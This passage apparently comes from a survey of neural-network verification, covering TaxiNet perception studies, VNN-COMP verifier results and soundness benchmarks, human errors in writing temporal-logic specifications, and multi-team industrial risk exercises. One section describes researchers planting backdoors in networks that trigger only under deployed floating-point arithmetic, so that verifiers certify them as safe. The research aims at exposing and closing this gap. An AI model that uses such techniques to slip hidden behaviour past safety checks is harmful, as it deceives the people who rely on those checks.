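The assumption matters even more for the safeguard in the same study. A check inspects the network's internal values for patterns associated with large errors, and 17.9% of pictures fail it. After a failure the system takes another reading, and after ten failures in a row it gives up. If the failures are independent, the probability of giving up at any one decision is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If whatever spoiled the first picture persists, the probability could be as high as 17.9%. Giving up is meant to be safe, so the model might mainly underestimate how often the aircraft stops.

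The simulator runs by Fremont and colleagues keep this connection between pictures, since a shadow or a missing centreline can stay in view for many frames. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes test pictures are drawn independently and conditions don't change over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by using separate error rates for different environmental conditions. A dark morning can then have a high error rate throughout, although the analysis still treats readings within each condition as independent.

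### Misreadings that would still be safe

Another approach is to calculate how wrong the vision system can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) does this for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of crops. The paper does not study TaxiNet, but the car's network also estimates a distance from a centreline and an angle.

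For each group of similar situations, the researchers estimated what the network typically reads for a given true position. They then calculated the widest margin around that reading within which no error could make the car's tracking worse. A program-analysis tool can check the controller's code for every reading inside the margin. The resulting verdict is that the car stays in its lane as long as every reading falls within the margin.

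Finally, Hsieh and colleagues measured how often the real network's readings fell within the margins in simulation. The share exceeded 90% in some conditions but was much lower in others. They warn against treating this share as the probability that the car is safe, because it depends on which test conditions they sampled. The conditional proof allows any sequence of readings within the margins, so it doesn't need errors to be independent, but it gives no guarantee once a reading falls outside them.

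*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to TaxiNet. The network's output has three bands each for position and heading, so there are nine possible readings. If the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, three of the nine are safe because they make the controller turn left. One of these wrongly puts the aircraft in the centre, but the error is harmless as long as the network reads the heading correctly. The researchers couldn't prove that the real network always gives safe readings, so they proposed a monitor that checks its outputs while the aircraft is moving.

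*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) returns to the taxiing problem that Katz and colleagues studied. It calculates how the set of unsafe starting points grows as the analysis covers a larger share of the network's errors on simulator pictures. It also shows that a controller that reacts too strongly to the cross-track estimate can steer the aircraft off the runway.

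### How far the results can be compared

| Study | Network | Substitute for the camera | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Boeing's design, trained again at Berkeley | Simulator pictures | Within 1.5 m after 10 seconds | Met in 55.2% of runs |
| Katz and colleagues | Small network, 8 × 16 grey pixels | Learned generator | Within 10 m | Proved for most starts |
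| Chakraborty and Bansal | Network for 360 × 200 colour pixels | Simulator pictures on a grid | Within 10 m | Failures found, by day and night |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues, error rates | Boeing's 24-layer network | Measured error rates | Within 8 m and 35 degrees | A probability, about 1% for a heading failure in two steps |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Lane-detection network for a car | Permitted margins of error | Car stays in its lane | Safe if readings stay within the margins |

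The groups did not all use the same trained network or the same pictures. Fremont's group and Păsăreanu's had the most similar setups, since both studied Boeing's system and had Boeing researchers as co-authors. Fremont and colleagues first tested a version that Boeing had trained, then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. They report qualitatively the same results, but their published numbers come from the copy. The two groups' failure rates still aren't comparable, because Fremont's aircraft often started well away from the centreline and had to return to within 1.5 metres of it, while Păsăreanu's started on the line and was allowed to drift 8 metres.

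Both groups' results suggest that the steering rules were adequate and the vision was at fault. When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the true position and heading, the aircraft met the requirement in all the failed cases they replayed. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise found no route to failure in their model when perception was perfect. This agreement is useful because the two models of motion are so different.

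Later work has added other versions of the taxiing task. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), for example, recreates it with a small simulated robot and a newly trained network. A result "for the taxiing problem" may therefore concern a different vehicle and network.

Isolating the effect of the camera substitute requires keeping the network fixed and changing only the source of the pictures. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes a comparison that passes pictures from different sources through the perception network and checks the resulting estimates against the true state, using pictures held back from training. This tests whether a substitute leads the network to make realistic errors, which matters more for a safety verdict than whether its pictures look right.

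## Controlled tests: many verifiers given the same question

In the case reports, each team built its own model, so opposite answers rarely proved that anyone had made a mistake. In VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, every tool receives files specifying the same network, range of inputs and property. If one tool answers "safe" and another "unsafe", the answers contradict each other, except in a few cases that depend on rounding.

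### How the competition works

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The network might classify photographs, and the property might require that its classification of one photograph stay the same under any change below a certain size. The property file describes what counts as a counterexample. A tool has to find an input that fits the description or prove that none exists.

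Researchers propose sets of related instances, called benchmarks, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Time limits are short. The 186 instances built on the ACAS Xu networks get 116 seconds each, although some originally ran for days. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,373 instances in the main track.

A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, so the penalties show where the organisers marked a tool's answer wrong. The published totals combine "safe" answers that another tool refuted with "unsafe" answers whose counterexamples failed when the organisers replayed them. A false "safe" could lead someone to approve a dangerous network, but an "unsafe" answer may be right even if its counterexample is faulty.

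### 2025: one millionth decides 433 answers

During the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues noticed that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. Some inputs that broke the property on the tool's machine did not break it on the machine that checked them. The organisers therefore scored all the answers twice, once requiring the replay to break the property exactly and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

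| Tool | Definite answers | Penalties, exact replay | Penalties, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,442 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,874 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,494 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

Exact replay led to 62 penalties among 13,174 definite answers in the main track (0.5%). The tolerance raised the number to 495 (3.8%). All 433 extra penalties were for "safe" answers.

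SobolBox received most of the penalties under both rules. This is expected because it samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs it can find, and answers "safe" if none of them breaks the property. In the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Without SobolBox, the share of penalised answers is 0.06% with exact replay and 0.5% with the tolerance.

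The choice of rule can move a verifier from first place to last on a benchmark. The CIFAR100 benchmark has 200 instances about networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. NNV returned "safe" on 190 of them, and the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with counterexamples on 29. That makes 219 answers for 200 instances, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. Under exact replay, both earned full points for those instances and NNV won the benchmark, but under the tolerance NNV received 19 penalties and came last.

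Some evidence counts against NNV here. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition overall, proved only 100 of the 200 instances safe. NNV's developers also say that one of their methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, though the report doesn't say whether they used it on this benchmark. A year later, NNV returned "safe" on 93 of the 200 instances in the CIFAR100 benchmark and received no penalties.

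### 2026: penalties with different causes

In 2026 the organisers penalised 1,135 of 25,515 definite answers in the main track, or 4.4%. Eight tools received penalties:

| Tool | Accepted answers | Penalties | Where the penalties arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
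| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate alone accounts for 84% of the penalties. Its author reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, so many of its "unsafe" answers may have been correct, but some were wrong. On a power grid benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved all but 7 of the 69 instances safe and Agate received 15 penalties, so at least 8 of those penalties were for instances with a safety proof.

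The penalties on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, probably have a similar explanation. NeuralSAT had no penalties there in 2025, and the two reports list the same version of the tool. But the replay rule changed, and it now rejects any counterexample whose input lies even slightly outside the permitted range. NeuralSAT received credit for 573 of the 662 instances that other tools showed to be unsafe. Adding its 86 penalised answers gives 659 of 662, close to its success rate the year before. It looks as if the penalised answers were correct that the networks fail, but came with inputs just outside the range.

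Without Agate, the share of penalised answers is 0.7%. Five tools had no penalties, including Vibecheck, which came second overall. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months.

### Safe unless someone objects

These rates count only the errors that somebody caught. An "unsafe" answer needs a counterexample, but the organisers accept a "safe" answer unless another tool refutes it. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false "safe" answer earns the same 10 points as a proven one.

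In a 2026 benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, ACT reported that all 200 instances were safe and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 safe and Vibecheck 111. On CIFAR100, ACT proved just 35 instances safe, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, though it may have a better method for transformers. It is unclear from the competition results whether ACT has a better method or a bug, because the benchmark's designers had removed every instance on which a standard attack found a counterexample. They acknowledge that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's answers also lowered the other tools' scores, which are relative to the best result on each benchmark. α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points out of 100 for its 123 proofs.

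Agreement between tools is weaker evidence than it might seem, because some of the tools are not independent. SuperSimple uses a software library from the α,β-CROWN team for its proofs, n2v is a successor to NNV from the same university, and one group at Stony Brook University built both nnenum and Vibecheck. A mistake in shared code or shared reasoning could make several tools wrongly return "safe" without penalty.

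One remedy is to build instances whose answers are known in advance. For the SAT ReLU benchmark, the designer generates 50 logical formulas that have a solution, meaning an assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula, and 50 that have none. Each formula is then encoded as a network that has a counterexample only if the formula has a solution. Most of the leading tools solve all 100 instances, but the benchmark accounted for 33 of SobolBox's penalties in 2025 and all 14 of SuperSimple's in 2026.

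### SoundnessBench: hidden counterexamples

Logic puzzles look nothing like the networks that people train, and tools often find the counterexamples in them easily. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, which contains image-style networks with planted counterexamples that common search methods tend to miss. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves an input in the direction that worsens the network's output fastest. It fails when no such path leads to the counterexample. If a tool then "proves" the network safe by faulty reasoning, the planted counterexample shows that the proof is wrong.

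In 2025 all 50 instances were unsafe, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for each one. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 30 but returned "safe" for 12 others. CORA found none and returned "safe" for 18. Kaulen and colleagues don't report what went wrong in either tool.

The official ranking used exact replay, and under it the organisers credited all 30 erroneous "safe" answers as correct, alongside α,β-CROWN's counterexamples for the same instances. They penalised the "safe" answers only when scoring with a tolerance. The competition had a benchmark with known answers, but the organisers didn't use those answers for scoring. They say they will explore doing so.

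The 2026 version has 60 instances, which are no longer all unsafe. Five tools, including CORA, each proved 14 instances safe without a penalty on any of them. NeuralSAT received 8 penalties. α,β-CROWN solved 59 instances and received its only penalty of the year on the remaining one. Its strong results warrant some caution because its team designed the benchmark and knows how the counterexamples are hidden.

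### Networks that are robust by construction

Planted counterexamples catch false "safe" answers, but catching false "unsafe" answers requires networks that are certain to be safe and hard to verify. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways to build them. For each, a short mathematical argument guarantees that no permitted change to the input alters the network's answer, so the correct verdict doesn't depend on any verifier.

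One construction sends the same number, s, through two neurons. Each neuron adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network subtracts one output from the other. Suppose that s can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and that the constants are 0.5 and 0:

```
score of the correct class = 0.1 + max(0, s + 0.5) − max(0, s)
score of every other class = 0
```

The first neuron's output is never smaller than the second's, so the correct class always scores at least 0.1 and wins. But many verifiers initially treat neurons separately. The first output can be as low as 0 and the second as high as 1, so a verifier that ignores their connection can guarantee only a score of at least −0.9. To prove the network safe, it has to split the problem into cases or track the shared number. The work grows quickly with the number of such pairs.

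Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, all of them safe, with a limit of ten minutes each. α,β-CROWN gave the correct answer on 193, NeuralSAT on 188, PyRAT on 160, Marabou on 122 and nnenum on 105. Most of the shortfall came from tools running out of time or being unable to read some types of network, rather than from wrong answers. No tool was best on every type of instance. PyRAT solved all 14 instances of one type, while NeuralSAT solved 6. NeuralSAT solved 27 of the 31 instances of another type, while PyRAT solved 19.

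Several verifiers reported violations that cannot exist, many of them because of numerical tolerances. For one type of instance, the researchers calculated exactly how far an input must move before the network's answer changes, then had the verifiers check inputs up to 99.9% of that distance. The correct result is "safe", but several tools returned "unsafe".

The researchers then tested distances slightly greater than the limit, where the correct answer is "unsafe". A popular verifier returned "safe", a more serious error, because of a bug in how it handled properties with alternatives, such as "class A wins or class B wins". Such properties are common because a classifier fails if any wrong class wins. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

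These tests cover only one kind of property, robustness to small changes in the input, and use artificial networks. They show that a verifier can make errors, but its error rate may differ on networks that people train for a task.

### Exact arithmetic and deployed arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs may be proving something about a slightly different network from the one that runs. The discrepancy arises in four steps:

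1. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In exact arithmetic, the order of the additions makes no difference.
2. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order can matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 from left to right, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it back to 16,777,216. Subtracting the large numbers from each other first gives 1.
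3. The file that describes a network doesn't fix the order. Software chooses it to suit the hardware, for example by splitting a long sum into parts that run at the same time. Manino and colleagues point out that common file formats leave out such details.
4. A verifier that reasons about exact numbers concludes that the sum is always 1. If the deployed network computes 0 and later layers react to the difference, the proof no longer describes the network's behaviour.

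Verifiers also round their own calculations, which is a separate source of error. A tool can guard against it by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The resulting proof holds for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network may add its numbers in an order the proof doesn't cover.

Szász and colleagues tested whether someone could exploit this gap. They built networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the deployed arithmetic differs from the arithmetic that a verifier assumes. For instance, a designer could make the network misbehave whenever the sum above comes to 0. The verifiers had to detect that the bad output was possible.

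| Planted network | Verifiers that detected the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Order1 | All |
| Order2 | Some |
| Order3 | None |
| Precision | None |

The successes depended partly on luck. Every tool caught Order1 because its backdoor also shows up when the additions run in the default order. On Order2, some tools may have succeeded because their estimates were loose enough to include the bad output, or because they happened to add the numbers in a different order. The paper proves that these methods offer no guarantee for a deployed network and concludes that none of the tested verifiers is sound in practice.

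An earlier attack, which Szász and colleagues discuss, used a network similar to Order1 to trigger rounding errors inside the verifier. It worked only on tools that rely on numerical optimisation. The newer attack does not rely on flaws in the verifier's own calculations, so more careful rounding there would not stop it.

The danger for ordinary networks is probably much smaller. Murray's search found failures at the standard distances only in deliberately altered networks. The 2025 competition shows that hardware can also change the verdict on an untampered network, but only when the counterexample is a borderline violation. The gap therefore matters most when the network's supplier has a reason to deceive the verifier.

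### Verifying the code that runs

A more direct way to close the gap is to verify the program that implements the network. General software verifiers already do this for other code, and they model each rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs that range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. 450 of the programs are safe and 462 are unsafe, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be right only about half the time.

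The researchers established many of the correct answers by trying every possible input, which is feasible because a function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion. They checked 58 textbook properties of functions such as the exponential and the square root this way, for example that a function never decreases or that its inverse undoes it. Only 42 hold in 32-bit arithmetic.

They used the same approach for 16 small networks trained to imitate a curve. They ran each network on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3 and found the input with the largest error. The verifiers then had to decide whether the error near that input could exceed each of six limits, three below the true maximum and three at or above it. Such problems are usually easier when the limit is far from the true maximum, but this didn't help the software verifiers.

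On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and no definite answer on the rest. About one in five definite verdicts was therefore wrong (3 out of 14). A user who receives a verdict from one of these tools should judge its reliability by that rate rather than by the 3%, which is a share of all programs.

The averages hide large differences between the tools. Manino and colleagues suspected that missing definitions of mathematical functions were part of the problem, since the C standard does not fully specify how these functions behave. They supplied explicit code for the functions, but this made little difference.

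Testing against known answers seems to help developers. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after a first version of the benchmark came out. But when the researchers ran versions of ESBMC, one of the eight tools, going back to 2018, some newer versions did worse than older ones. A tool's past record is therefore weak evidence about its latest release.

For now, neural-network verifiers can handle much larger networks than software verifiers can, and they rarely receive penalties, but most of them analyse an idealised network. Software verifiers analyse the code, but they seldom reach a verdict and are often wrong when they do.

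### Questions made to fit the tools

In all of these tests, someone chose the question before the tools ran, and often simplified it so that the tools could handle it. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the benchmark designers' descriptions, which acknowledge these simplifications. The vision transformers are shallower and narrower than usual, and they replace one standard component with another that is easier to analyse. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of a well-known network with a much smaller one. The power-grid benchmark allows changes in electricity demand that, according to its designers, don't exactly match physical laws.

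Network size is another limit. Many of the networks have fewer than a million parameters. The largest has 138 million, and some of its instances allow changes to only a few pixels. An error rate measured on these networks is weak evidence of how the same tools would perform on a modern language model, which has billions of parameters.

The safeNLP benchmark shows how much can depend on the question. Part of it concerns a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. The designers generated variations of each such sentence and used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, they drew the smallest box that contains all its lists. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

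In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 1,080 instances, each returning 418 "safe" and 662 "unsafe" verdicts. But a user might phrase the question in a way the designers didn't generate, and the numbers representing it could fall outside the box the verifiers checked, where a "safe" verdict doesn't apply. An "unsafe" verdict may rest on a point in the box that doesn't correspond to any sentence, which would make the counterexample spurious. Running more verifiers on the same file wouldn't reveal either problem.

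In both 2025 and 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances for the ACAS Xu networks and reached the same totals, 139 safe and 47 unsafe. This is strong evidence about the ten properties tested, but none of those properties rules out the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

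## Experiments with independent analysts

The tools in a verification competition all receive finished files that already define what "safe" means and what the system's surroundings may do. People make those decisions beforehand, often from a few paragraphs of English. Some experiments on this step tested individuals on one formula at a time. In others, from the nuclear and chemical industries, several teams each assessed the same plant.

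### Judging whether a formula does its job

Most of the experiments on formulas use temporal logic. One version, signal temporal logic (STL), describes how measured quantities such as speed and distance behave over stated intervals of time. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) sets out its grammar, in which three operators do most of the work:

```
G[0,10] (gap > 2)              the gap stays above 2 metres for the next 10 seconds
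F[0,10] (speed = 0)            the car is at rest at some moment in the next 10 seconds
braking U[0,10] (speed = 0)    the car comes to rest within 10 seconds and brakes until then
```

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well 62 people could judge such formulas in a game of capture the flag. The game is played on a grid, and the blue team has to bring a flag home without meeting a red player. Participants saw the starting positions and a formula that blue's plan had to satisfy. They then chose whether every plan that satisfies the formula wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and still loses. Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases and earned 67 cents for every correct answer.

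On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is slightly below the 15 they could expect to get right by answering "valid" every time, since half of the 60 formulas were valid.

Participants were usually right about valid formulas but usually wrong about formulas that let blue lose, which is the more dangerous kind of error. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, with a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (a rank correlation of 0.28 with the score). Siu and colleagues found no significant benefit from rewriting the formulas as indented English or decision trees, and no significant effect of length or nesting.

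Most participants had little or no background in formal methods, and only 13 counted as familiar with them, so the 45% is not an estimate of how often professional verification engineers go wrong. The participants also had no software to help them. A verifier could have found the losing plans, but only because the rules of the game provide a second, trusted definition of success to check the formula against, and the designers of a real car rarely have such a definition.

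Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe formal specifications as interpretable. None included a test of that claim on people other than the paper's authors.

### Writing formulas from English

An analyst who models a system has to write specifications as well as read them, and writing seems to be harder. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues (2022) studied students in formal methods classes and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a relative of STL that orders events without measuring time. Participants translated English into logic and logic into English, and decided whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They tended to do well when translating into English, but translating into logic was "fraught with errors". Greenman and colleagues consider translating into logic perhaps the most important of the three tasks, since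 nobody can apply the logic without writing it correctly.

One common error was to leave out an "always" or an "eventually". Suppose a car must brake within 2 seconds of any collision warning, and two teams write this down for a one-minute drive:

```
Team A:   G[0,60] (warning → F[0,2] braking)
Team B:   warning → F[0,2] braking
```

Team A's formula covers every warning during the minute. Team B forgot the "always", so its formula covers only a warning at time zero. If the first warning comes 5 seconds into the drive and the car ignores it, the car violates Team A's formula but vacuously satisfies Team B's. The teams could use the same network and environment model and still report "unsafe" and "safe". These verdicts are divergent, although the cause is a mistake.

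The word "until" causes subtler trouble. In linear temporal logic, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but in everyday English, someone who promises to wait until the rain stops hasn't promised that it will stop. Some participants wrote "x until y, and eventually y". The addition is redundant, so the formula is correct, but it suggests the writer doesn't realize that "until" already requires y to happen. That writer could then get the next formula wrong. Greenman and colleagues found signs of such hidden misunderstandings in spot checks but did not count them systematically, so the error counts leave out some of the confusion. Some errors, though, might have disappeared if participants had used their normal software, which can check a formula's meaning as well as its grammar.

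Siu and colleagues summarise two older lines of work on Z, another specification language. Bollin and colleagues found that students on a verification course correctly interpreted 89% of symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. Vinter and colleagues found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training, and that trained computer scientists sometimes applied the shortcuts of ordinary language instead of logic, especially when a formula referred to things in the real world. A familiar label can therefore mislead a trained reader, so terms like "RSS safety distance", whose formula differs between models, need care.

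### Reading what a verifier returns

When two teams disagree, someone has to understand the counterexample. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) asked automotive engineers at Bosch how hard this is. The engineers split each requirement into smaller ones for individual components. A program can check whether the smaller requirements together guarantee the original one. If they don't, it returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of states with the value of every variable, and the engineer has to find the fault in it.

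Researchers surveyed 41 engineers and found that formal notation, inconsistent requirements and verification results were difficult to understand. Most respondents still thought formal verification could make systems safer. The researchers then showed 13 engineers who knew formal methods an explanation that names the faulty components and highlights the relevant states and variables. Most found it easier and quicker to understand than the raw output.

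That is weak evidence about accuracy because the study had no control group, mainly recorded opinions, and was run by researchers evaluating their own explanation method. Siu's participants were confident even when they were wrong, so testing whether engineers understand a counterexample would give much better evidence than asking them whether they do.

### Language models as translators

Engineers have begun to use language models to turn English requirements into temporal logic, and *Feedback Makes Perfect* proposes a framework for doing so. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that the task still needs accurate human supervision because language models make errors.

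An engineer can have a model translate the same sentence ten times and compare the results. A satisfiability checker, which determines whether any course of events can make a formula true, is better for this than comparing text, because formulas that look different, such as "always not x" and "not eventually x", can mean the same thing. The engineer can use the checker to look for a course of events that satisfies one translation but violates the other. If none exists in either direction, the translations are equivalent. For the two braking formulas above, the checker might return a drive with a warning at 5 seconds and no braking. Someone who knows cars but no logic can then say whether that drive should count as a failure.

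Ten equivalent translations show that the model is consistent, but they could all be wrong. "The car must stop within 2 seconds of a warning" might mean 2 seconds from when the warning starts or from when it ends. If the model always picks the first reading, comparing its translations will never reveal the ambiguity. Several engineers, or several unrelated models, would be more likely to expose it.

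### The Ispra exercises

None of these studies had people build complete models of the same system. The nuclear industry did this in the 1980s to estimate how often equipment fails. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy organised four exercises, in each of which several teams analysed the same realistic problem. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, lists their subjects as systems reliability, common cause failures, human reliability and sequences of events. The Joint Research Centre's *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988) explains that even fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to combinations of smaller faults, produced surprises, although analysts had considered the technique well established.

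In the exercise on common cause failures, in which one cause disables several components at once, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). In an early exercise on systems reliability, each team gave a range of error around its estimate, and these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. Someone who read only one team's report would therefore have underestimated how far another competent team's estimate might differ.

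Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human reliability exercise, as Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, records. They estimated how likely operators were to make mistakes. Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, describe how the organisers narrowed the task in three phases:

1. Each team decided for itself which human failures to analyse. The teams picked different ones, so the results were hard to compare.
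2. The organisers defined the failures. The teams still modelled them differently and reached considerably different probabilities.
3. The organisers also prescribed how to break each task into steps, along with a common event tree for the calculation.

Boring and Joe attribute much of the disagreement in the second phase to how finely the teams divided a task. Suppose an operator has to close a valve and then check it. One team might give the whole task a failure probability of 1 in 100. Another might put forgetting the valve at 1 in 100 and missing the error during the check at 1 in 10, for a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. But whatever distracted the operator the first time may also make them miss the error during the check, in which case 1 in 1,000 is too low. The teams with finer breakdowns often neglected such connections, so some of their probabilities were unrealistically low.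 The TaxiNet study that multiplied the probabilities of successive misreadings risked the same error.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The best documented exercise of this kind is ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report how seven teams from six European countries assessed an ammonia store that feeds a fertiliser factory. The store has a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams could visit the site, and all received the same documents and the same answers to their questions.

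Each team first looked for hazards on its own. Their findings differed substantially in the details, but every team identified the most important hazards. The teams then assessed the same eleven accidents. Six teams estimated how often the accidents would happen, though not all six covered every accident. The organisers later had them recalculate with shared assumptions about the plant. The table shows the highest estimate for each accident divided by the lowest.

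| Accident | First round | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ten-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 248 | 248 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 153 | 3,133 |
| Twenty-inch refrigerated pipe breaks | 102 | 15 |
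| Refrigerated storage tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| Eight-inch feed pipe leaks | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised storage tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Four-inch pipe to the factory breaks | 12 | 19 |

In the first round, the median gap was about 150-fold. Many of the causes were mundane. One team counted 10 metres of feed pipe and another counted 1,000. One team assumed the ten-inch pipe was used for 20 hours a year and another assumed 8,000. The teams also took failure rates from different handbooks, or different numbers from the same handbook, and disagreed about whether to include valves and flanges.

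For the recalculation, all the teams assumed 10 metres of pipe and the same number of deliveries, and the organisers also fixed how long several of the pipes and tanks were in use. The median gap fell to 44-fold, and the gap for the ten-inch pipe almost disappeared. The teams had discussed each other's results at a workshop beforehand, so the shared assumptions may not explain the whole reduction. The closer agreement also doesn't show that the estimates are right, because the organisers chose the shared values to make the results comparable.

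Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences are basically ten- to a hundred-fold, except for the truck unloading arm, but in their own figures four of the eleven gaps are still above 100, and three grew. The largest increase, for the truck's tank, comes from one team raising its estimate from 7.4 in a billion per year to 4.7 in a million. The shared assumption can't explain this, because the team had already assumed ten deliveries a year. Its first figure equals an annual failure rate of 6.5 in a million, scaled down to ten hours at the site. The second is close to the rate for a truck that stands there all year, so the team may have forgotten to scale it down. Without that estimate, the gap is 80-fold.

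### Outliers and definitions

For the truck unloading arm, one team expected an accident about once in 500 years. The other five estimates ranged from once in 170,000 years to once in 6.7 million years. The first team had considered four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. It found data only for the first and guessed the rest, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call this team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that the other five are much closer together.

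The outlier may have been too pessimistic, but trucks do sometimes move while connected, and a lack of data on a cause doesn't make its probability zero. If the other teams' failure rates already included some of these causes, the outlier is probably wrong. Otherwise, the majority left out a real cause of failure. The same can happen in formal verification when one team's environment model includes an event that the others omit. That team's "unsafe" verdict should lead to an investigation of the event, however many teams answered "safe".

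The teams also used the same words for different accidents. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the outer concrete wall held, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Their estimates of how far a dangerous concentration of gas would spread ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. The organisers rated the sources of uncertainty by importance and gave the definition of the accident five stars, more than they gave any of the frequency estimates.

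Some of the disagreement came from poorly understood physics, which clearer definitions would not have settled. If a ship's tank spills ammonia onto water, some of it dissolves and some evaporates. The teams' figures for the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%, and the resulting danger distances ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Narrowing that gap would take experiments with ammonia and water.

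The organisers use "operational" uncertainty to mean differences that arise from analysts' choices, such as their judgement, their national practices and the data they can obtain. They distinguish it from gaps in scientific knowledge, and they class most of the causes of disagreement they found in the frequency estimates as operational.

### From different numbers to different decisions

A large numerical gap does not always change a verdict. The Dutch planning rules described by Lauridsen and colleagues limit the individual risk from new plants to one in a million per year. Individual risk is the chance that an accident kills someone who stays at a given spot around the clock. Five teams produced comparable maps of the area where the risk exceeds this limit, with average radii of 820, 925, 1,150, 1,325 and 1,676 metres.

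If these areas were circles, three teams would judge a house 1,000 metres from the plant too close, and two would judge it far enough away. At 500 metres all five would judge it too close, and at 2,000 metres none would. Their models would differ just as much at all three distances.

The exercise contains a real example of such agreement. Another Dutch criterion limits how often an accident may kill many people at once. At a frequency of one in 100,000 per year, it tolerates 10 deaths. The teams' figures ranged from 20 to 2,000, so all of them found the plant unacceptable despite a hundredfold difference. (The organisers had invented a dense population nearby to bring out differences, so this says nothing about the real plant.)

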